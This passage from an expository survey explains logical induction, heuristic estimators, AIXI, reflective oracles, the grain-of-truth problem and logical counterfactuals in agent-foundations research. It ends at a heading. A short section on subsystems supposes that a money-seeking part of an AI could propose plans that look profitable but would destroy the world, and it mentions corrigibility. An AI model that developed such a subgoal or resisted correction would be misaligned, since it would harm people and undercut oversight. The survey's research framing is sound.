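Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea of a Dutch book but limited the bookmaker's computing power. Their definition starts with a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists that give each sentence a price between zero and one dollar. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of ten cents for "the digit is a 7" expresses a probability of one in ten.

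A trader is a program that outputs an order each day for buying and selling shares. The order can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. The trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

Orders must also vary continuously with the prices, to avoid a paradox. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below fifty cents. A trader that bought it below fifty cents and sold it at fifty or above would profit at every possible price. A trader with a continuous strategy has to pass gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither.

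To decide whether a trader is beating the market, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "world" that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. On day n it has to make the published sentences true and obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If Tᵢ is the trader's order on day i, including the cash spent or received, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

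W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W still possible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks a limited sum and its possible winnings grow without limit.

A trader can profit in this way without being right about any particular sentence. Suppose it pays $2 for ten shares in one sentence and $3 for ten shares in another, and the deductive process then publishes a proof that at least one of them is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither sentence is ever proved. A trader that could repeat this forever would exploit the market.

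A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. The main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

### How to construct one

The proof builds the market explicitly. It needs a list of all efficient traders, but no general test can determine whether a program is efficient. The construction therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and substitutes an empty order whenever the program exceeds the limit. The resulting list includes every efficient trader.

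Some of these traders would lose money without limit, so the construction next makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy trades exactly like the original until an order could take its losses past its budget in some remaining world, and then the construction scales the order down.

One large trader then combines all the copies. It multiplies the orders of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so its total losses can never exceed two dollars. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too. The large trader would then also exploit the market, because a fixed fraction of unlimited winnings is still unlimited.

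It remains to find prices that the large trader can't beat. Its order on a given day involves finitely many sentences, so we can treat their prices as a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. Now adjust each price by the rule

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)),

where selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. The rule raises prices when the trader wants to buy, lowers them when it wants to sell, and keeps them between zero and one dollar. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, and neither can make a profit.

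A program may be unable to find these prices exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices that limit the large trader's possible gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The large trader's total gains then always stay below a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

### Betting on the digits of π

The digit example needs one change before we can apply the criterion to it. A program can compute the n-th digit of π in time polynomial in n, so if the market had to price that digit on day n, efficient traders could work it out, and the price would move towards zero or a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues use much later digits, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out. The sentence "this digit is a 7" stays short,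 but checking it soon becomes infeasible.

Suppose the price of the n-th of these sentences on day n keeps falling to eight cents or less. A trader can buy a share at that price, wait until the deductive process settles the digit, and then buy the next cheap one. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are sevens, ten thousand purchases cost at most $800 and return about $1,000. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk stays limited while its profit grows without limit. It would therefore exploit the market, but no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor. So the price cannot keep falling to eight cents, or to any other fixed level below ten. Similarly, a trader that sells when the price is too high ensures that it cannot keep rising to any fixed level above ten. The price of the n-th sentence on day n therefore approaches ten cents as n grows.

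The trader may have to wait longer than the age of the universe between purchases, which the definition allows.

The argument also assumes that the trader will find sevens a tenth of the time. The exact theorem requires this for every infinite selection of digits that an efficient program could make with the help of the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that π is unpredictable in this sense. If the digits are as hard to predict as they look, the theorem explains why one in ten is the right probability.

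Another result needs no such assumption. Exactly one of the ten sentences that give the digit as 0 to 9 is true, so their prices must add up to nearly a dollar once n is large. Otherwise a trader could make a guaranteed profit by buying or selling one share of each.

Logical inductors also learn patterns among theorems before the theorems are proved. If an efficient program can list an infinite sequence of theorems, the price of the n-th one on day n approaches a dollar, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. This early learning is their main advance, since Abram Demski had already published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities become coherent in the limit.

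### Which desiderata does it meet?

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that a major obstacle in this subject was not knowing what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had instead collected desiderata, properties that a solution must have or that they hoped it would have. The paper lists seventeen.

| Desideratum | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computable approximability | A program can produce and refine the probabilities | Proved |
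| 2. Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the probabilities become coherent | Proved |
| 3. Approximate coherence | They nearly respect logical relations along the way | Proved |
| 4. Statistical patterns | Unpredictable digits of π get about 10% | Proved |
| 5. Calibration | About 80% of claims priced at 80 cents are true | Proved where the proportion settles down |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without proof | Proved |
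| 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory that a program can list keeps a positive probability | Proved |
| 8. Universal inductivity | With unlimited time, predictions rival those of an ideal, uncomputable predictor | Proved |
| 9. Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly follow Bayes' theorem | Proved |
| 10. Introspection | A reasoner has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs | Proved |
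| 11. Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Proved |
| 12. Approximate inexploitability | No practical Dutch book | Met by definition |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a generalization approaches certainty as its cases accumulate | Not met |
| 14. Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15. Decision rationality | It spends its effort on claims that matter to a decision | Not met |
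| 16. Counterpossible questions | It gives reasonable answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| 17. Old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts already known | Unclear |

The construction is designed only to be computable and inexploitable, and the next ten properties on the list follow from those two. This is good evidence for the definition, because different people had proposed these properties over several decades for different reasons, and a single condition about betting yields them all. In Carnap's terms, the definition is fruitful. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that readers may disagree about how well the construction achieves some of the properties, because several hold only in the limit or with errors that vanish slowly.

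No method can have all seventeen properties. The conflict appears with the claim that the axioms of Peano arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. For each n, a program can check that no proof of up to n characters ends in a contradiction, and a logical inductor's prices for these claims approach a dollar. Gaifman's requirement would make us certain of the general claim too. But Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove the general claim if they are consistent, and non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of an unprovable claim below a dollar.

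The conflict remains even without non-dogmatism. A program that was coherent in the limit and met Gaifman's full requirement would converge on the truths of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. People who think we should become certain of a generalization when every instance of it holds can keep Gaifman's requirement, but then no computer can approximate their ideal. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's requirement to keep computability.

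### What price should the digit have today?

None of these theorems fixes a price for the 87,653rd digit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. By the same theorem, a logical inductor could price our digit at ninety cents every day until the calculation was finished. The criterion rules out mistakes that go on for ever, so it does not answer the original question about one digit on one day.

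No program can calculate, in general, how long we have to wait for good prices. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is provable. We could then determine whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever outside a margin after the deadline for that margin. This would eventually happen for every unprovable sentence, because its limiting price is below a dollar. We would then have a test for provability in arithmetic, and no such test exists.

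Mercier and colleagues would find this a serious weakness. They show that a program can approach coherent probabilities in the limit but cannot calculate them, and they consider such probabilities useless to finite beings, who never know how close they have come. Their paper doesn't discuss logical induction, but a logical inductor's limiting prices are probabilities of this kind. Its prices before the limit are more useful than the objection suggests, since they become reasonable for late digits of π long before anyone can compute those digits. We still have no general way to calculate how late a digit must be for this to hold.

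The construction is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which weighs many competing predictors by their success, as many practical methods now do. Soares and Fallenstein would accept an unusable ideal too, since they took Shannon's unusable chess program as their model. But Shannon's program finds a best move in every position, while the logical induction criterion doesn't identify a best price for any sentence on any day.

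Many different markets satisfy the logical induction criterion. Changing the order in which the construction lists the traders can change the prices. So can replacing the traders' polynomial time limit with a stricter one, which gives a faster but less capable inductor. If a sentence has a proof or a refutation, its price converges to the same value in every inductor. If it has neither, its limiting price is strictly between zero and a dollar, by a margin that can shrink as the shortest program for writing out the sentence gets longer. The theorems don't imply that this limiting price is the same for any two inductors. The rival definitions of computability in the 1930s turned out to define the same functions, but nobody has yet shown anything comparable for probabilities of mathematical claims.

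Prices also change for reasons that are hard to follow. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the updating mechanism "is not very transparent". They leave room for a more principled account of how a single logical discovery should change a single probability. Someone who proves that our digit is odd should presumably move from one in ten to one in five, but the criterion does not require this on any particular day.

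Claims already known to be false raise a separate difficulty. Once we know that a digit is 3, the probability of "the digit is a 7" goes to zero, and the criterion gives no clear guidance about what else would have been true if it had been a 7. Mathematicians can sometimes answer such questions. They may say, for example, that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves, even though in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. This lack of guidance matters for theories of choice that rely on logical counterfactuals.

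### Estimating from a given set of arguments

A different approach is to ask what someone should believe after considering only certain arguments. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a hypothetical algorithm that would answer this, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π) of Y's value. As with a proof checker, somebody else has to supply the arguments, but a heuristic estimator also accepts arguments that fall short of proof.

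For our example, let Y be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. With no arguments about the digit, the estimate should be 0.1. It should rise to 0.2 if we supply a proof that the digit is odd, and become 0 or 1 if we supply the full calculation. Christiano and colleagues work through a longer example, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. At first each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78.

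An estimator like this would give a definite answer for one digit at one moment, which the logical induction criterion doesn't. But to define one, we have to say which estimates are right, and so far we have only partial lists of the properties they should have. Some properties are exact, such as that the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and that if the arguments include a proof that Y is at least zero, the estimate of Y should also be at least zero. Others are still informal, such as the principle that we should treat two parts of an expression as independent until an argument connects them.

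The 2024 paper tries to make one more principle exact, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then we should have

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

If the estimator's current estimate of the sum of digits is 90, it should also predict that its estimate after one more proof will be 90, on average. If it predicted a higher average, its current estimate should already be higher. Ordinary conditional expectations also have this property.

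A program could satisfy the equation without estimating anything well, by recognizing any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and returning the required number as a special case. So although the equation is exact, it doesn't capture what the researchers wanted from it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider accuracy, which we can check from outside the estimator. Over a known distribution of expressions, the estimator's average error should be zero, and its errors should be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This test is harder to cheat, but passing it can take too much computation. They show that computing an accurate linear estimator for the expected product of jointly normal random variables is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, for which no efficient method is known.

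### Which parts are now open problems?

Garrabrant and colleagues have solved one exact version of the question by proving that there is a computable market that no efficient trader can exploit. Anyone who understands the definitions can check the proof, even if they disagree with Garrabrant and colleagues about what good reasoning is. The proof that no computable probabilities can be coherent is equally definite.

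Their work also raises exact questions that the paper doesn't answer. A faster inductor will presumably take more days to reach good prices, and they suggest that measuring this trade-off could lead to open problems. No computable bound covers every provable sentence, but someone could fix a narrower class, such as claims about unpredictable digits, and ask how good the prices can be after a given amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that every accurate estimator for their product problem, including nonlinear ones, is intractable to compute. A proof or a fast algorithm would settle the conjecture.

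The question about the 87,653rd digit is still informal if it means what someone should believe after ten seconds' thought. We can all agree on one in ten, but we lack a definition that gives both this answer and a probability for Goldbach's conjecture after the same amount of thought. Mercier and colleagues ended their 2026 paper still unsure how to define a computable probability that "in some sense, learns *logically*". They suggest allowing for worlds whose sentences contradict one another, and requiring only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B should conclude B. Garber required much the same in 1983, but this still permits a probability of nine in ten for the digit, instead of one in ten.

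## Is embedded agency one problem or several?

In the full version of their survey, *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) sort ten problems, including logical uncertainty, into four groups. They insist that these are "not four separate problems" but parts of a single one.

"Embedded Agency" is an "informal survey of obstacles" and doesn't define an embedded agent precisely enough for anyone to prove theorems about it. It lists four ways in which such an agent differs from one that acts on its environment from outside, as a person playing a video game does. An embedded agent has no well-defined inputs and outputs, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. The paper warns that these differences are entangled. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain a copy of the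 agent, and then it is unclear which actions count as the agent's own output.

In the closing part of the original series, Garrabrant places his group's earlier, separate problems under embedded agency, which he describes as the theme behind most of what the group is curious about. He presents the problems as intellectual puzzles and mostly doesn't try to link each one to a particular way AI systems might fail. Shared curiosity can help people choose what to work on, but it doesn't give them a way to test whether they have solved a problem.

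### What AIXI takes for granted

At each step k, up to a final step m, Hutter's ideal learning agent AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It chooses its action by the formula

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the brackets after argmax, max and Σ show what varies. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a general-purpose computer, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The last sum covers every program that would answer the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards. A ten-bit program counts for 1/1024, and an eleven-bit program counts for half as much. The square brackets add up the rewards. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do, and assume that the agent will choose its best action at every later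 step.

Nearly every part of this formula assumes that the agent is outside its world. The computer U receives actions and returns observations, so the world can affect the agent only through its senses, whereas a blow to the head can affect a person's brain directly. The maxima compare what would follow from each action, as if the agent could try them all from outside the world. An agent inside the world takes only one, and which one it takes is a fact about that world. The last sum requires the agent to consider every computable environment, but an embedded agent has no room for a complete model of even one.

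AIXI's list of possible worlds also leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI, because every environment in the sum is computable and AIXI is not.

### Four groups of problems

Demski and Garrabrant call the first group of problems "decision theory". Ordinary theories of choice start with a function that gives an outcome for each action, but an embedded agent isn't given one. For example, if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether each should choose as if it controlled both.

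The problems about world-models concern how an agent can reason well with a model that leaves out most of the world. They include logical uncertainty and the question of what an agent should do when it discovers that its goal rests on a mistaken picture of the world. For example, an agent told to protect solid objects might learn that they are mostly empty space.

A third group, "robust delegation", concerns trust in successors. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor decides what the successor will be like, but afterwards can't understand everything it does. Corrigibility belongs here, because the successor has to accept correction from something less intelligent than itself.

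The last group is about subsystems. An agent that wants to save the world may need money and set up a part of itself that cares only about money. That part might then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. A part with a different goal could also arise by accident, because an agent that searches through a rich enough set of possible solutions may find one that is itself an agent.

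| Part | Exact version so far | Status | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | An agent that searches for proofs about taking $5 or $10 | Proved to go wrong: given enough time, it takes the $5 | An agreed account of what would have followed from the other choice |
| World-models (logic) | A market in mathematical claims that no efficient trader can exploit | Solved by logical induction | The right probability for one claim on one day |
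| World-models (other agents) | The grain-of-truth problem: find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to itself | Solved with reflective oracles | Limits on computing power |
| Trust in successors | An agent that trusts a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound | Löb's theorem blocks the simplest version | Learning the right goals and accepting correction |
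| Subsystems | None | Stated only in words | A definition of a subsystem with a goal of its own |

### How two reasoners go in a circle

The grain-of-truth problem comes from economics. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with prior probabilities for the strategies the others might use, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior meets this condition, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

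This result was attractive because it explained how rational players could reach an equilibrium that economists had usually just assumed. But the theorem doesn't provide the priors. We need a set of strategies such that, when players spread their beliefs over the set, their best replies are also in it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that contains a best reply to any prior over the set. The strategies are for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. All but one of the strategies cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The remaining strategy has no fixed round, so it never defects first. If you're fairly sure I will defect in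 round ten, your best reply may be to defect from round nine, which is another strategy in the set. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best replies fall outside the set.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the obvious repair, adding the missing replies, never ends. Suppose Ann's best reply is missing from the strategies that Bob considers possible. Once Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and so may his own best reply. If Ann hasn't considered that reply, she adds it, her best reply changes, and Bob has to start again.

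A prior can't give positive probability to every strategy either, because there are uncountably many. It can include all the computable strategies, which are countable, but the best reply to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

Game theorists proved several results that seemed to rule out a large solution. Hutter nevertheless put the question on a published list of open problems in 2009.

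### Matching pennies with an oracle

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code.

If each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. No other method of perfect prediction would work either. If the first player is certain to choose heads and the second knows this, the second chooses tails. But the first player would know that too and would switch to tails to match. A device that determines whether any ordinary program will halt doesn't help, because the players would have to use the device, and it doesn't work on programs that use it.

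A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p. It must answer yes if the program returns 1 with a probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle.

For example, take a program that queries an oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below one half, the program would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and x would be 1. If x were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer no and x would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x is exactly one half. The program then returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle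 is allowed to answer at random.

Now let the two players use such an oracle. Say that the first player chooses heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player wins with probability q by choosing heads and 1 − q by choosing tails. To compare the two, it writes a small program that returns 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2 = (q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q

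and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. It plays heads if the answer is yes. The second player wants the coins to differ, so heads is worth 1 − p to it and tails is worth p. Its program returns 1 with probability

((1 − p) − p + 1) / 2 = 1 − p

and it also plays heads if the oracle answers yes.

Suppose q were above one half. The oracle would always answer yes to the first player, so p would be 1. The second player's program would then never return 1, so the oracle would always answer no to the second player and q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were below one half, p would be 0 and q would have to be 1, which is also a contradiction. So q must be exactly one half, and the same reasoning applied to the second player makes p one half as well. Both questions then fall exactly on the threshold, the oracle answers each at random, and each player chooses either move with equal probability.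 This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the players reach it even though neither program was written to randomize.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that when players choose this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions correctly. Here a player is just another program in the environment, whereas classical game theory needs a list of players and treats them as a special kind of object.

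### Why such an oracle exists

The program that disobeys the oracle also illustrates the idea of the existence proof. Suppose a graph has the oracle's probability of answering yes on the horizontal axis and the probability that the rules then require on the vertical axis. The graph is flat at 1 to the left of one half and flat at 0 to the right. A correct oracle is a point where the graph meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there. If the graph simply dropped from 1 to 0, it would jump over the diagonal. But the rules allow any probability at exactly one half, so the graph has a vertical line there, which crosses the diagonal.

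For the complete oracle, Fallenstein and colleagues assign a probability to every question and every program at once. Their rule for revising these probabilities applies the conditions on the oracle and moves every program forward by one step of computation. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities needs no revision. Kakutani's theorem is like Brouwer's, but it allows a rule to return a range of allowed values instead of a single one.

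The 2015 proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave a method that does so in a weak sense. At stage k, their algorithm considers the first k questions, rounds the answers to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each program for only k steps, so it can check in finite time whether a set of answers violates the rules within those steps. It extends answers that pass and backtracks when no extension does. Because each stage has finitely many choices, the algorithm backtracks to any stage only finitely often, so its answer to each question eventually settles, though it can't detect when. The oracle is therefore limit-computable, like a logical inductor's limiting prices.

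### A solution that its authors corrected

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to answer the question that Kalai and Lehrer had left open. They took every environment that a program with access to one reflective oracle can produce, which includes all the computable environments. Some programs never finish and so leave part of the probability unassigned, and the oracle assigns the rest consistently. In 2016 they proved that the best policy for an agent whose beliefs cover this whole class can itself be computed with the oracle. The class therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind, and each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

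Having a grain of truth isn't always enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Suppose that one player in matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But if it starts out nearly certain that any change of policy will lead to a reward of zero forever, it never experiments and so never finds out it is wrong.

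To avoid this, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling. An agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The random choices make it explore. If all the agents do this in any computable environment, then for any margin ε, the probability that a given agent is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. The conference paper states this result, and the multi-agent proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

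Nine years later, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reported in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayesian players in a known game, while the 2016 paper had concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games. In the new paper, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues build the required set of strategies and prove that Bayesian players who draw their beliefs from it come close to an equilibrium in any computable repeated game. They could notice and repair the mismatch because the 1993 question was exact, and it is hard to imagine a similar correction to a claim to have solved embedded agency.

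Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the older impossibility results don't apply. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that every randomized strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart in the set that takes only actions the randomized one takes with at least some minimum probability. Strategies that consult a reflective oracle need not have such a counterpart. Dean Foster and Peyton Young changed the payoffs in matching pennies by small random amounts, so that a player's two choices would almost never be exactly equal in value and the player would stop randomizing. But the new theorem covers a countable set of games, which doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

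The solution depends on everyone using the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Under some reflective oracles, both drivers keep left, and under others, both keep right. If the drivers used different oracles, they could crash even though each reasoned correctly according to their own. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also want to know to what extent reflective oracles are the only solution. A proof that other solutions lead to the same strategies would be evidence of the kind that the equivalence proofs of the 1930s provided for computability.

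### What happens to AIXI when it predicts itself?

Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's computable environments with ones that can consult a reflective oracle, which lets it include agents like itself among its hypotheses. It was introduced partly because researchers assumed that a simpler change would fail. AIXI predicts its observations and rewards but takes its actions as given, and the simpler change is to make it predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards as the output of a single program.

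Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and test the assumption. They consider an environment where the reward is always equal to the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. A person would see the pattern almost at once, and ordinary AIXI learns it too. But they prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action.

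This result changes if we rescale joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. They can add up to less because some programs stop before producing that symbol. With the rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every computable deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

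The failure is less damaging than it sounds because it depends on sequences of actions that joint AIXI may never produce. Joint AIXI's own decisions are too complex for any of the programs it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter could prove little about what it will do. They assumed the worst case instead, as if an enemy were picking its actions, and no program can compute the harmful sequences. They say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well when it chooses its own actions. So there is still no proof that embedding AIXI in the obvious way makes it fail, but whether it does is an exact question.

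*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the idea of an agent that predicts itself. Meulemans and colleagues replace the environment with a "universe", a single law that generates both the agent's actions and what happens to it. The agent's actions can then be evidence about everything else. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it sees a reason to cooperate. In classical game theory, the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

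The first main theorem of Meulemans and colleagues assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's prior gives positive probability to the true universe. Under this assumption, the agents' play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with other agents' choices. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so this is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Further conditions lead to a stronger equilibrium based on the true correlations.

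To show that suitable beliefs exist, Meulemans and colleagues prove the existence of a "Reflective Universal Inductor", a predictor that covers all computable universes and can also make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracle. Its prior favours universes that take less information to describe, and one program used twice takes less to describe than two unrelated programs. They prove that the agent therefore expects some similarity between itself and others from the start. Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent should also treat its choice as a reason to expect similar choices elsewhere. The paper's theorems show what follows if it does, but they don't settle whether doing so is rational.

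### Removing the boundary

All these models keep the list of possible actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues begin with finite sets of both and define the universe containing the agent as a law about sequences drawn from those sets. The agent is uncertain about what it will do, but not about which events count as its actions. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already tried to do without such a list in 2012, in a framework called space-time embedded intelligence. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes their aim as replacing AIXI's unrealistic assumptions, such as perfect memory, huge computing resources and an inability to modify itself.

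In Orseau and Ring's framework, the environment computes the agent. At each moment t it produces a new agent πₜ, which may have a different program and different hardware from the one before. Actions and observations disappear as separate things, since whatever the agent does or learns is part of how one agent turns into the next. The value of a history of agents is

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ(πₜ₊₁) ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

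where ρ is the probability that the environment produces a particular next agent, u scores the history so far, and γ gives different weights to different times. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value, among programs up to some maximum length.

This is exact, and it is closer to the informal idea of an embedded agent than anything based on AIXI's inputs and outputs. But it depends on ρ, which has to contain all the laws of the world. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Orseau and Ring's admission that "we greatly lack insight into" ρ, and notes that the framework has no method for working it out from observations. Wyeth and Hutter think the most extreme version captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. The framework meets Carnap's criteria of similarity to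 the original concept and exactness, but it is not yet fruitful. It also leaves the choice of the first agent to a designer who can compare all the candidates before the world starts, so it still depends on a chooser outside the world.

It has proved easier to model an agent that is smaller than its world than one with no boundary separating it from that world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an agent as a small machine inside a larger computation that can simulate any algorithm. The number of states the machine can be in limits how much it can remember and compute. This captures an agent that is smaller than its world, which reflective AIXI doesn't. But the definition still assumes a boundary, because it labels one part of the computation as the machine's input and another as its output.

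The exact results cover different parts of what Demski and Garrabrant mean by embedded agency. Reflective oracles let agents reason about worlds that contain agents like themselves, and the agents and the rest of the world are programs of the same kind. That removes two of AIXI's false assumptions. But every agent in these theorems has unlimited computing power, so the theorems don't address how to reason with a model much smaller than the world. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and add that it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already compute everything in its class has no obvious reason to want a faster processor. The grain-of-truth problem has been solved, but its formulation assumes that the agent knows where it ends and the world begins.

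Demski and Garrabrant could still be right that the difficulties have a common source. Logical induction and reflective oracles both handle self-reference by looking for a fixed point, which is some evidence for this view. A theorem showing that solving one problem also solves another would be better evidence. Fallenstein and colleagues have proved one such link, between an agent's ability to predict its rivals and its ability to choose well against them. They showed that an oracle that answers the players' questions correctly also gives them an equilibrium. Trust in successors would need a similar link to the other groups of problems, and nobody could yet state such a theorem for subsystems.

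## Is there a right answer about what an agent would have achieved by choosing differently?

A chess program chooses a move by comparing what would follow from each legal one. Suppose the program is deterministic, so it always plays the same move in the same position, and here it moves a knight. Consider the claim "if the program had moved its bishop, it would have lost a pawn". Anyone with the code and enough time can prove that the program doesn't move its bishop here. The claim's premise therefore contradicts the code, and standard logic lets us derive anything from a contradiction.

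Chess programmers can ignore this problem, because the rules of chess determine what follows from either move without any reference to the program. An embedded agent has no such rules. Its own code is part of the world it reasons about, so with a good enough model of that world, it can predict what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant ask how it should then reason about its other options. It seems to need logical counterfactuals like the claim about the bishop.

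Conditional probability is no substitute. The probability of a reward given an action is

P(reward and action) / P(action)

and for an action that the agent is certain not to take, this is zero divided by zero.

People can consider what would happen if they chose differently because they don't know in advance what they will choose, and an agent with the same ignorance might be able to as well. But it would have to stay ignorant of its choice while it deliberates. In the five-and-ten problem, the standard example of this difficulty, an agent chooses worse after thinking for longer.

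### Löb's theorem

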